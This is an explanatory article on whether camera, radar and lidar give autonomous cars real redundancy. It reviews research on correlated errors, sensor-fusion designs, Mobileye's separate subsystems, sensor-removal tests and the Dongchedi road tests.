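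Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million cases. The paper's test statistic implies that if the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of those cases, which gives an error correlation of about 0.59. This is one of the worst pairs, and many other pairs never failed together.

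The students had not copied from each other, but four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. At least two missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Difficult geometry plays the same role here as snow in the blizzard example.

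Defenders of the voting method objected, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they acknowledge that the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and that the result concerns one application. The experiment shows that the usual calculation overstates the reliability of voting, but not that voting is useless. Every version also received the same input, which limits how well the result applies to cars, because the experiment resembles several programs reading one camera more than a camera and a radar.

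Gottschalk and colleagues ran a similar experiment with neural networks. They trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset and small color photographs of animals and machines from the CIFAR10 dataset. They varied whether the two networks in a pair learned from the same images, had the same architecture, and had starting weights set by the same method. They repeated every combination ten times.

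Networks trained on the same images had error correlations of about 0.71 on the letters and 0.74 on the photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Networks trained on separate images each misread about 10% of the letters, but when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62% of the time.

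They also tried to remove the correlation between two networks' errors by penalizing them during training for making the same mistake. A heavy penalty pushed the correlation on the letters below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. A light penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, which is useful, but left the correlation near 0.5, far from independence. If five ordinary networks, each wrong on about 9% of letters, made independent errors, all five would be wrong on about six letters in a million. In the experiment, all five were wrong on about four letters in a hundred.

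The last experiment comes closest to a car with several sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits (3D-MNIST) to five different angles, flattened each view into a picture, and trained one network on each view. The average correlation dropped to about 0.25. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Giving the networks different inputs lowered the correlation much more than giving them different designs or training data, although the digits differ from the letters in other ways too.

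This is only modest evidence about cars. A second viewing angle is more like a second camera than a radar, and the paper says that its results do not carry over directly to physically different sensors. The networks it tested were wrong in roughly 10 to 35% of cases, and nobody knows whether the same correlations would hold for errors that happen once in 10,000.

The figure near 0.6 may be somewhat too high even for the toy task. On images where both networks gave nearly all the probability to one answer, the correlation was close to 1. Mislabeled images could explain part of this, because a wrong label counts as an error against every network that reads the image correctly.

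### Cameras and lidar on real roads

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide measurements from actual sensors. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset and noted which of 187,544 labeled objects each one found. They wanted to improve sensor fusion and did not report error correlations, but the correlations can be calculated from their percentages. When the two miss rates p₁ and p₂ differ, p₁p₂ replaces p² in the formula, and √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) replaces p(1 − p).

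| Distance | Cameras miss | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Within 10 meters, the lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed. Adding lidar at that range would cut misses by a factor of 3.6 if the car accepted every correct detection from either detector. Beyond 50 meters, lidar found only 24% of the objects the camera missed, because an object that far away is small in the image and returns few laser points. So lidar helps least with distant objects, which a fast car especially needs to detect.

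These correlations are lower than those Gottschalk and colleagues found between networks reading the same images, as expected for sensors that rely on different physics, but they are still far too high for the multiplication rule. If the lowest, 0.16, also held for two channels that each miss one hazard in 10,000, both would miss about one hazard in 62,000. That would be a sixfold improvement over one channel, while independent channels would give a 10,000-fold improvement.

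The miss rates in the table are high partly because the test was strict. It scored each frame separately and included distant and partly hidden objects. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true box enough when viewed from above, so a camera detector that found a car but misjudged its distance could be scored as missing it. A moving vehicle has many frames in which to detect the same object, and needs to detect it early enough, not in every frame. The correlations also depend on which detectors are chosen. Cao and colleagues did not separate the results by weather or light, where a shared cause would matter most, and they did not test radar.

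Other research describes such causes without estimating a correlation. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, and that this significantly increased safety violations in the driving systems tested. Strong light would not affect radar, but a software fault might. Possenti and colleagues point out that frozen frames and delays corrupt sensor data before fusion begins. They also warn that software designed to catch single faults may overlook combined ones, such as bad weather acting on a sensor that is already worn or out of position.

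### What to do when two channels disagree

So far the calculation has counted only misses. It has also assumed that the car acts whenever either channel reports a hazard, and that rule adds false alarms. Suppose each channel also reports a hazard that isn't there on one stretch of empty road in 10,000. The results for the two simplest rules are then:

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, correlation 0.6 | False alarms, correlation 0.6 |
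|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Act if either reports | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 7,100 |
| Act only if both report | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 17,000 |

If two sensors' errors are independent, acting on a report from either sensor nearly eliminates misses but doubles false alarms, and requiring both to report does the reverse. Both are excellent trades. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the trade is poor, because each rule cuts one kind of error by 40% and increases the other by 40%.

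The table also partly supports Musk's objection that a second sensor creates conflict. With two yes-or-no channels and a fixed rule, a carmaker cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. The table favors radar by giving both channels the same false-alarm rate. If a radar raised a false alarm on one empty stretch in 100, braking whenever it detected an obstacle would make false alarms about a hundred times as common as with cameras alone. Tesla's old radar had this problem because overpasses and manhole covers set off false alarms.

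When the cameras and radar disagree about whether there is a hazard, one of them is wrong. If the cameras are wrong, removing the radar eliminates the disagreement but leaves the error. Software also doesn't have to settle every disagreement by the same rule. It can account for how likely each sensor is to be wrong in the current conditions.

Suppose one stretch of road in 10,000 has a real obstacle, and the radar detects nearly all of them but raises a false alarm on one empty stretch in 1,000. Now suppose the radar reports an obstacle and the cameras show nothing. In clear weather, when the cameras miss one obstacle in 10,000, the chance that the obstacle is real is only about one in 100,000, and the car should ignore the radar. In fog thick enough that the cameras miss half of all obstacles, the chance is about one in 21, which may not justify emergency braking but does justify slowing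 down. Musk's answer, to believe vision, is therefore correct for most driving but wrong in some of the conditions where a second sensor is most valuable.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, show how much the rule for combining channels matters. They ran up to five different detection networks on images from one camera in a driving simulator. The best single network scored 0.588 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. Four networks together scored 0.609 when at least half had to agree, but only 0.493 when all four had to. Adding a fifth network, the weakest, lowered the score under every simple voting rule they tried, even though it was sometimes right when the other four were wrong. It raised the share of cases in which at least one network was right from 95.0% to 95.6%.

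A third independent channel avoids the table's trade-off between misses and false alarms. If each channel has the error rates assumed there, and the car acts only when at least two of the three report a hazard, misses and false alarms both fall to about one in 33 million. Shared errors undermine this benefit too, because two channels that are wrong together outvote the one that is right.

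## Merging sensors in one network or keeping them separate

Voting between a camera and a radar requires a separate result from each, which many systems don't produce. Instead, one neural network processes data from both sensors and outputs a single set of objects, so the sensors share one channel. Whether the radar can compensate when the camera misses an object then depends on how the network learned to use the radar data.

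### Four ways to combine a camera and a radar

Suppose a car is approaching a truck that has stopped on a highway. Low sun has washed out the car's camera image, but its radar is receiving a strong echo from the truck. The car's response depends on where its software combines the camera and radar data.

In early fusion, a single network receives the raw data from both sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a design that adds radar readings to each image as an extra layer, alongside red, green and blue. Such a network can use evidence too weak to justify a detection from either sensor alone. But it produces no separate camera and radar results, so engineers cannot easily see how its learned weights resolve a disagreement between the sensors. It will detect the truck only if it learned in training to rely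 on radar when the image is washed out. A single calibration error that matches radar echoes to the wrong pixels can corrupt the whole output.

Mid-level fusion gives each sensor its own first stage, which turns raw data into features (numbers that summarize patterns such as edges or clusters of echoes). Later stages merge the features and produce one list of objects. When sensors disagree, learned weights again determine how much each one counts. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* that these weights usually depend on what the features contain, not on whether the sensor is working properly. One badly degraded sensor can therefore make the design fail, because its damaged features flow into the shared stages. In the example, the washed-out image may outweigh a good radar echo.

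Engineers can instead run a separate detector for each sensor and compare the results with a written rule, which lets them see each disagreement and choose how to settle it. With only two detectors, a single error can still hide the truck or stop the car on an empty road, depending on the rule. A two-out-of-three vote withstands any single detector's error, though not a bug in the voting software. Combining conclusions is usually called late fusion, but the term is not always limited to separate detectors. Zhou and colleagues apply it to DORN, a distance estimator that merges the two sensors' features inside one network.

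A car can also have a simple safety channel that detects imminent collisions and can override the main system to brake. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), the main path handles comfortable driving and has no safety rating. The safety path has reduced perception and planning, meets the highest automotive safety rating, and runs continuously so it can take over immediately. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a similar backup for learned perception, using simpler, non-AI algorithms.

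A radar-based safety channel would brake for the truck even if the main network missed it. Disagreements are easy to settle because the safety channel always overrides the main network, but a single false alarm is then enough to brake the car. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several such architectures, lists this weakness along with the limited range of actions a fallback can take. It also describes a variant that reduces false alarms by coupling the safety channel's perception to the main system's. Engineers may then develop the two together, though, and both could make the same mistakes.

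BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away in some conditions, uses both a fused main channel and separate checks. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, each check computes a safety limit from one sensor channel, and the car switches to a fallback trajectory if it violates two or more limits. This prevents one sensor's false alarm from triggering the switch, but it also means the car has to rely on the fused channel for a hazard that only one sensor detects.

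The same paper notes that ISO 26262, the standard for failures in car electronics, lets a maker build a channel to a lower integrity level only if the channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. A radar that does only part of the camera's job would not qualify. An independent brake also works only when it is switched on, and Uber had disabled the factory emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

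### Why a merged network may rely on one sensor

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error. If one source of data is enough to get nearly every example right, learning from the others reduces that error very little.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, illustrate this with a small mathematical model in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. In the model, a camera, a radar and a lidar each give the wrong answer with a small probability ε, independently of the others. The radar and lidar answers are easy to read off, but the camera's answer is the product of three inputs, a pattern that standard training learns slowly.

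Suppose three sensors each have an error rate ε of one in 1,000. If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and let the majority decide, the result is wrong only when at least two sensors are wrong together, which has a probability of about 3ε², or three in a million. If they train one network on all the data, its error rate stays near one in 1,000 for a very long time during training.

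The single network soon learns to use the radar and lidar, which agree in 998 of every 1,000 examples and are almost always right when they do. In the other two, the network has to guess and is wrong about half the time, so it makes one error in 1,000, no better than either sensor alone. The camera could show which sensor is right, but only those two examples in 1,000 train the network to use it. Learning to use the camera therefore takes on the order of 1/ε, or 1,000, times as long as training a separate camera network.

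The model is artificial and assumes that sensors make independent errors, which real sensors don't. Mobileye also sells the approach that the model supports. But the model explains how a network can have enough information to correct a mistake and still not learn to do so. It does not predict which sensor will dominate on real roads, where the camera usually supplies far more detail than the radar.

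### Camera-radar networks with one sensor corrupted

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested five published camera-radar networks, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance. Four use mid-level fusion, and the fifth is DORN. They ran the networks on nuScenes recordings, corrupting the data from one sensor at a time.

The study used eight camera perturbations. Three were kinds of blur that resemble dust or dirt on the lens, four were kinds of motion blur, and one imitated the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations changed the measured distances, added false points or deleted real ones. All were software changes to recorded data, so the study involved no physical attack on a car.

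The table shows the change from each test's own baseline. A lower detection score is worse, and so is a higher distance error.

| Network | Measure | Mild vertical blur | Strong vertical blur | 70% of radar points deleted | Radar distances off by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −20% | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection score | −14% | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +37 to 48% | +116 to 175% | +4% | +21% |
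| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +251% | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN | Distance error | +104% | +333% | +2% | +17% |

The ranges for RC-PDA cover two sets of camera results.

Zhou and colleagues describe the detection networks as robust to radar attacks, but the radar seems to have contributed little, since deleting most of its points hardly changed the results. This fits the paper's explanation that such networks commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the image does not show the stopped truck, the software discards the radar echo that would have revealed it.

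The detection scores may also understate the damage. Under nearly every strong camera perturbation, RADIANT's score fell to about 0.27 and CRN's to about 0.35, and neither fell much further. The study altered only front-camera images, but nuScenes cars have six cameras, so the remaining score may come mostly from the other five. If so, the networks missed almost everything in the front camera's view even though the radar covering it was intact.

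Mild camera blur did far more harm than the loss of most radar points in all five networks, so in these designs radar provides little protection against a bad camera image. We can't calculate an exact ratio of the two sensors' importance from the table, because strong blur and the loss of 70% of radar points are not equally severe faults. The radar data in nuScenes is also sparse, and a network trained with a newer, denser radar might rely on it more.

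### Weighting each sensor by its condition

A merged network can do better if it estimates how well each sensor is working before it combines the sensors' data. Tao and colleagues built such a network for a camera and a lidar in August 2026. During training, their software damages areas of the camera images and lidar scans and records their locations. Each sensor's part of the network learns to assign high uncertainty to those areas.

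While the car is driving, the system multiplies the features from each area by e^(−ηV), where η is a learned positive constant, so features from a damaged area shrink toward zero. It also shifts weight between the camera and the lidar overall. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the system can ignore that corner and keep using the rest of the image.

In tests, the system drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometers in the CARLA driving simulator. The simulated car had one front camera and one lidar. Each sensor fault lasted an entire route. Camera faults included blackout, glare, mud, low light and vibration. Lidar faults included a blocked wedge of the view, dust, and returns lost to rain or fog. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.

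| Design | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Reliability-weighted fusion | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Equal-weight fusion did worst in every condition. With a damaged camera and an intact lidar, it scored 3.7 points below the damaged camera alone. That gap could be chance, since the scores have standard deviations of roughly 5 to 7 points over three runs, but the car got no visible benefit from its intact lidar.

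Reliability-weighted fusion beat TransFuser, an established mid-level design, by 10.5 points with the camera damaged, 8.5 with the lidar damaged and 13.7 with both damaged. The evidence for the first two gains is moderate, since each is slightly less than two standard errors, and the evidence for the third is stronger. In a separate test with about half of both sensors' data damaged, turning the weighting off raised the typical error in the planned path from about 0.3 meters to 1.3.

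The system was trained on the same kinds of faults used in the driving test, although the routes were new and some faults were more severe. Its protection also depends on detecting the fault. Losing the camera signal completely raised the estimated uncertainty to 37.5 times normal, but a shift in the camera's colors raised it only to 1.1 times. The color shift may be harmless, but a dangerous fault that raised the estimate equally little would go undetected. For a total outage, Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback.

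The comparison omits a car that simply switches to the intact sensor, so the scores cannot show whether weighting the sensors works better than keeping them separate. A car that switched to lidar alone would still have trouble with traffic lights, because lidar cannot detect their color. The lidar-only car in this study often ran red lights.

### Mobileye's separate subsystems

Mobileye has argued for years that merging sensors early wastes their independence. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a driverless system with two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings and applies the company's rules for keeping a safe distance. To check that either could drive alone, Mobileye ran a separate test fleet with each. It later combined the two subsystems in its robotaxi prototypes.

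Mobileye claims in its safety methodology that the probability of missing a critical object equals the product of the two subsystems' miss probabilities. It therefore says it needs only tens of thousands of hours of data to validate each subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions for an early-fusion system. It can also update one subsystem without revalidating everything. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company claims the resulting system would be at least a thousand times safer than human drivers.

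Building the subsystems separately avoids shared code and shared training, an advantage over one merged network, but it does not make their errors independent. Cao and colleagues found that the errors of the camera and lidar detectors they tested were far too correlated to support the claimed reduction in testing. Mobileye's second subsystem also has radar, which should help in fog, but tens of thousands of hours of testing cannot establish how rarely the two subsystems fail together.

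Industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid also objected, in an article reposted by MacSurfer, that the code combining the two subsystems can have its own bugs, so testing each subsystem separately leaves that code untested. This is a fair point, though a short comparison rule is much easier to check than a large neural network.

When two subsystems disagree, the car also needs a rule for which one to follow. Braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a need to brake would triple unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. In 2024 Mobileye presented a different rule, called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. For a yes-or-no decision such as braking, the car follows the camera if the radar agrees with it and otherwise follows the lidar, which amounts to a two-out-of-three vote.

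Three systems may give three different answers to a question such as where the lane runs, so a vote does not work. Instead, the primary system proposes an answer and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback's answer. The car fails only if at least two of the three systems fail, so with independent errors its failure probability is again at most about 3ε².

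Mobileye's products follow the original design to different degrees. SuperVision grew out of the camera subsystem and relies on the driver as the independent check. Chauffeur has lidar only in front, so a vote among three kinds of sensor is possible only in the forward view. This matches an undated plan in which Mobileye called for three levels of redundancy ahead and two elsewhere.

Mobileye Drive, the driverless system on Volkswagen's ID. Buzz, comes closest in hardware. Its four chips are split between two computers. If one computer burns out, the other can pull the vehicle over safely, a Mobileye representative says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. The second computer protects against hardware failure but would not correct a perception error in software that both run.

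It is less clear whether Drive still has two subsystems that could each drive alone. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a mix of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms, with several independent kinds of sensing. The company's June 2026 announcement of its own robotaxi service also uses the term "Compound AI" and does not mention True Redundancy. But Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz still describe processing the sensors separately before combining them, with an end-to-end network as an extra, less reliable component. Mobileye seems to have kept the principle of separate channels, but not necessarily the strict division into two complete systems.

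*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also sets a more modest safety target than the older claim of a thousandfold improvement. It requires a system to fail no more often than human drivers and to eliminate unreasonable risks. This is a minimum, so it does not contradict the older claim, but meeting it depends much less on multiplying two small probabilities.

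### Which designs keep the benefit

Separate detectors and independent safety channels preserve diversity best, because a radar can report a hazard that the camera software missed. The benefit depends on how correlated their errors are and on the rule for settling disagreements. BMW's rule, for example, reduces false alarms but gives somewhat less protection against missed hazards.

Early and mid-level fusion can improve everyday accuracy, but neither ensures that one sensor can back up another. Networks that weight all sensors equally, or that use radar only to refine what the camera has found, can lose most of the benefit of redundancy even though all the sensors are still installed. Weighting sensors by their estimated reliability recovers some of that benefit for faults the network detects.

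If a carmaker removes radar from a camera-dominated network and performance barely changes, that is a reasonable argument for dropping radar from that network. But the result is weak evidence of how many crashes the same radar could prevent if it had its own detector and could apply the brakes.

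## Testing a vehicle with one kind of sensor removed

A carmaker that wants to remove a sensor has to show that the vehicle still works without it, even after another part fails. The basic method is ablation, which means removing one component and measuring what changes. The result depends on what the engineers measure, because a good average score can hide the one situation in which the sensor mattered.

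### The steps of a removal test

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, describe a procedure for driverless (Level 4) vehicles. Its steps, in order, are:

1. List the operating conditions, such as night, rain and fog, and what the vehicle must be able to do in each.
2. List the faults to plan for, from a dirty lens to a dead computer.
3. Decide what the vehicle must still do after each fault. It may have to keep driving with reduced abilities, or only come to a safe stop.
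4. Remove the sensor and check every required ability in every condition, with and without each fault.
5. Repeat the check separately for the front, rear, left and right of the vehicle.

Engineers compare costs only among designs that pass, so a saving can't make up for a lost ability.

How many sensors a vehicle needs depends largely on what it must do after a fault. If a robotaxi has to finish its trip after its radars fail, its cameras and lidars must be able to do most of what the radars did, but they can do less if it only has to stop safely. Checking each direction separately matters because a car whose front radar has failed may still measure the speed of vehicles behind it with its rear radar, but not the speed of the truck ahead.

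### An example with invented numbers

Ferreira and Fallahi tried the procedure on an imaginary vehicle with 18 parts, including four cameras, two lidars and two radars. They chose all its parameters for illustration, so the results do not show which sensors a real vehicle could lose.

Each type of sensor has a score between 0 and 1 for each ability, and each condition multiplies that score. For measuring another vehicle's speed in fog, a camera ends up with 0.18, a lidar with 0.33 and a radar with 0.90. The scores combine as follows:

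Combined score = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

One sensor of each type, all with a full view ahead, would together score 0.945. Without the radar they would score 0.45, or 48% of the original. The example requires 85% in normal operation, 70% if the vehicle has to keep driving after a fault, and 50% if it only has to stop.

Ferreira and Fallahi use the formula only to give each extra sensor a smaller benefit than the last. It looks like the probability that at least one of three independent sensors works, but their rule does not assume independence. Engineers have to model shared causes of failure separately, so passing the test doesn't show that the remaining sensors fail independently. It also doesn't show that the original vehicle was good enough, because every score is relative to that vehicle.

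In fact, the complete vehicle failed six of the directional checks before anyone removed anything. Its worst result was for measuring speed ahead in fog after all the radars had failed. It passed only when Ferreira and Fallahi relaxed the requirements, letting it stop instead of driving on after losing all its cameras, all its lidars or all its radars. They tried 32 combinations of rules for sensor faults, and the vehicle passed under four. They then tested changes to the design under those four:

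| Change | Cases tried | Cases that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | 72 | 2, both the rear camera |
| Remove two parts | 612 | 0 |
| Turn one sensor to face another way | 96 | 40 |
| Turn one sensor and remove another part | 680 | 24 |
| Merge one sensor into another of the same type | 192 | 130 |

The 612 cases are 153 pairs of parts, each tested under four sets of rules. Merging did best, partly because the model includes an unsupported assumption that a front lidar can take over 50%, 75% or 100% of a rear lidar's abilities, including its view behind the car.

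The largest saving, 5.55% of lifetime cost, came from merging the rear lidar into the front one at the 50% setting. This design saved money under all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions that Ferreira and Fallahi tried, but only 0.75% in the worst case. These figures exclude towing and interrupted trips, which would be more common in a vehicle that stops after more kinds of fault.

Judging by the example's numbers, removing a whole type of sensor, as Tesla did with radar, would make the vehicle fail its requirements, though the example doesn't include this case. If the vehicle can't meet the 70% requirement in fog after its radars break, it can't meet the higher 85% requirement when built without radar.

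### Detecting objects with cameras alone

A real removal test needs measured scores. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) compares object detectors on nuScenes recordings, both unaltered and with bad weather or strong sunlight added by software. None of the detectors was specially trained for these conditions. The score is mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100.

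| Detector | Sensors | Unaltered | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| SARFusion | Both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

The camera detector scores 34 points below BEVFusion on unaltered recordings, 46 below in rain and 58 below in snow. The gap narrows to 26 points in fog because fog affects lidar too. The lidar detector loses 26% of its score in fog, and the camera detector loses 20%. Lidar is therefore a much better backup for cameras in simulated snow than in simulated fog.

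The sunlight result for DETR3D is suspicious because it exactly matches the unaltered score. The score for FCOS3D, another camera detector in the study, fell from 23.9 to 17.2 in strong sun. The study gives no separate scores for night, and it doesn't test radar, although *RAF* (2026) describes radar-only detectors as strongly resilient to weather.

These figures overstate today's gap, since the camera detectors date from 2021 and SARFusion from 2026. On the standard nuScenes test, the camera detectors that Zhao and colleagues list improved from 35.8 to 42.2 within about a year, while combined camera and lidar detectors improved only from 68.9 to 72.5 between 2022 and 2026. If camera detectors kept improving, the gap in ordinary conditions has probably narrowed, but the study includes no recent ones to confirm this. It offers even less evidence of narrowing in snow or rain.

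### Driving with and without lidar

Better detection doesn't always improve driving. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) built two nearly identical end-to-end networks for driving through road works, one with a camera and one with a camera and lidar. The lidar module makes the network only about 4% larger. They trained each network for its own sensors, which makes the comparison fairer than damaging the lidar data of a network trained to use it, as Tao and colleagues did to study faults.

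Both versions drove 211 routes in the CARLA simulator. The table gives their driving scores, which again reflect route completion and infractions.

| Weather | Camera | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Fog | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Storm | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| All routes | 63.0 | 64.4 |

The lidar and camera versions differ by only 1.4 points overall. The lidar version completed about six more routes successfully but had 47 collisions, against 45 for the camera version. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The choice of network mattered far more, since two other driving networks scored 59.3 and 26.1 on the same routes.

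However, both versions of the car, including the "camera" one, had a separate lidar that controlled its speed and could bring it to a complete stop. The experiment therefore shows that lidar added little to choosing a path at speeds up to about 20 mph, but it does not show that a car without lidar would brake in time.

Sahu and colleagues also tested path planning on real recordings, training on three road-works scenarios and testing on a fourth. Adding lidar again gave a small benefit, raising the accuracy of the predicted work-zone boundaries from 0.509 to 0.549 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on lane boundaries fell slightly, from 0.895 to 0.882, and the predicted driving paths were equally good with and without lidar.

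### Disturbing the sensors on a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested how well results from recordings carry over to the road. The study used a Volkswagen Passat and 72 software perturbations, such as simulated glare, fog and noise. Forty-one altered camera images and 31 altered lidar data.

The researchers first applied the perturbations to recordings, then to live sensor data as the car drove itself at 20 km/h (12 mph) along part of a 450-meter public street. Some perturbations ran too slowly to use on the road. One realistic snow model took more than half a minute per lidar scan, so they wrote faster approximations of the weather effects.

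For the camera system, steering error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. None of the five worst cases on recordings was among the five worst on the road. For lidar, lost detections had a correlation of 0.40 with failures.

Results from recordings can be misleading. Randomly thinning the lidar points cut detections to 74% of normal, yet the car still completed its route. Adding one kind of noise to the points on other vehicles left 97% of detections intact, but the car collided at all three noise strengths. During the drives, the system sometimes lost a detected vehicle for a moment. These gaps don't show up in an average, but they can be enough to make a car steer into a parked vehicle.

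Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the camera network on perturbed images, then tested the original and retrained versions on the car three times each in real glare, raindrops, mud and wet conditions. The original completed one of its 12 runs, and the retrained version completed all 12. This is good evidence that better training can fix some camera failures without adding a sensor. But the training and test runs used the same street, and 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a failure rate of about one in five.

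The study compared an end-to-end camera system with a modular lidar system, so differences between their failures could come from either the sensors or the software.

### The Dongchedi road tests

The best-known public comparison favoring camera-only cars comes from Dongchedi, a Chinese car platform backed by ByteDance. In July 2025 it released tests of driver-assistance systems in 36 models on a closed highway and on city roads. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the six highway scenarios:

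- The car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle.
- Road works close the lane.
- At night, a truck sticks out into the lane beside road works.
- At night, an unlit car blocks two lanes.
- A vehicle merges aggressively from an on-ramp.
- A boar runs across the road.

*Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) describes a test whose nine urban scenarios included a child running into the road. Each car had one attempt per scenario, which it either passed or failed.

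ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs (24%), and that 26 models passed 103 of 233 city runs (44%). Electrek's headline figure of "216 crashes" is wrong, because 216 is the number of highway runs there would have been if all 36 cars had attempted all six scenarios.

The Tesla Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six highway scenarios. The other 34 models together passed 34 of 171 runs, or 20%. The Teslas' lead on the highway is too large to be luck alone, and two of the highway scenarios took place at night, when lidar should have had an advantage. A Leapmotor C10 with lidar drove into the back of a truck. In the city scenarios, the Model X passed eight of nine and the Model 3 passed five.

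This test shows that a camera-only car can outperform cars with more types of sensor, at least in these conditions. It doesn't show that removing sensors made the Teslas better, because the cars also differed in software, training data and how closely they followed other traffic. Results varied widely even within a brand. TechNode (2025) places Xpeng's G6 among the better performers and its P7+ among the least reliable. Tesla's Model X failed the highway scenario with road works, while its Model 3 failed the one with a boar. The cars had only one attempt per scenario, so some results could change on a second try.

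Critics said that Dongchedi tested cars at different speeds and following distances, and alleged that people had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had used standard conditions and that the results applied only to the scenarios tested. China's state broadcaster CCTV first presented the highway video as a joint project with Dongchedi, then removed its name from the post. Uneven speeds or following distances would weaken any ranking of the cars, but none of this proves that the results were wrong.

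Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), from the month before Dongchedi's test, rated the Tesla Model S only "Moderate" and four other cars "Very Good". These ratings don't contradict Dongchedi's results or settle which sensors are best, because Euro NCAP grades how well a system keeps the driver engaged and what safety backup it provides.

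### Rare conditions and software updates

Dongchedi's highway tests included no heavy rain or fog, the conditions in which a second type of sensor should help most. Some official tests exclude such weather on purpose. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026), from Southeast Asia's car safety program, requires good weather for tests on public roads and rules out heavy rain, snow and blowing dust. This makes the tests safer and their results easier to compare, but a car could pass them all even if removing its radar had made it drive worse in bad weather.

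Scoring can also hide rare failures. Under ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026), when testers meet the same situation several times, they discard the lowest 10% of scores before averaging. If a car handles a situation well nine times and badly once, that average excludes the bad result. The protocol deducts points separately for some errors, such as speeding, but a safety test should give the worst result more weight.

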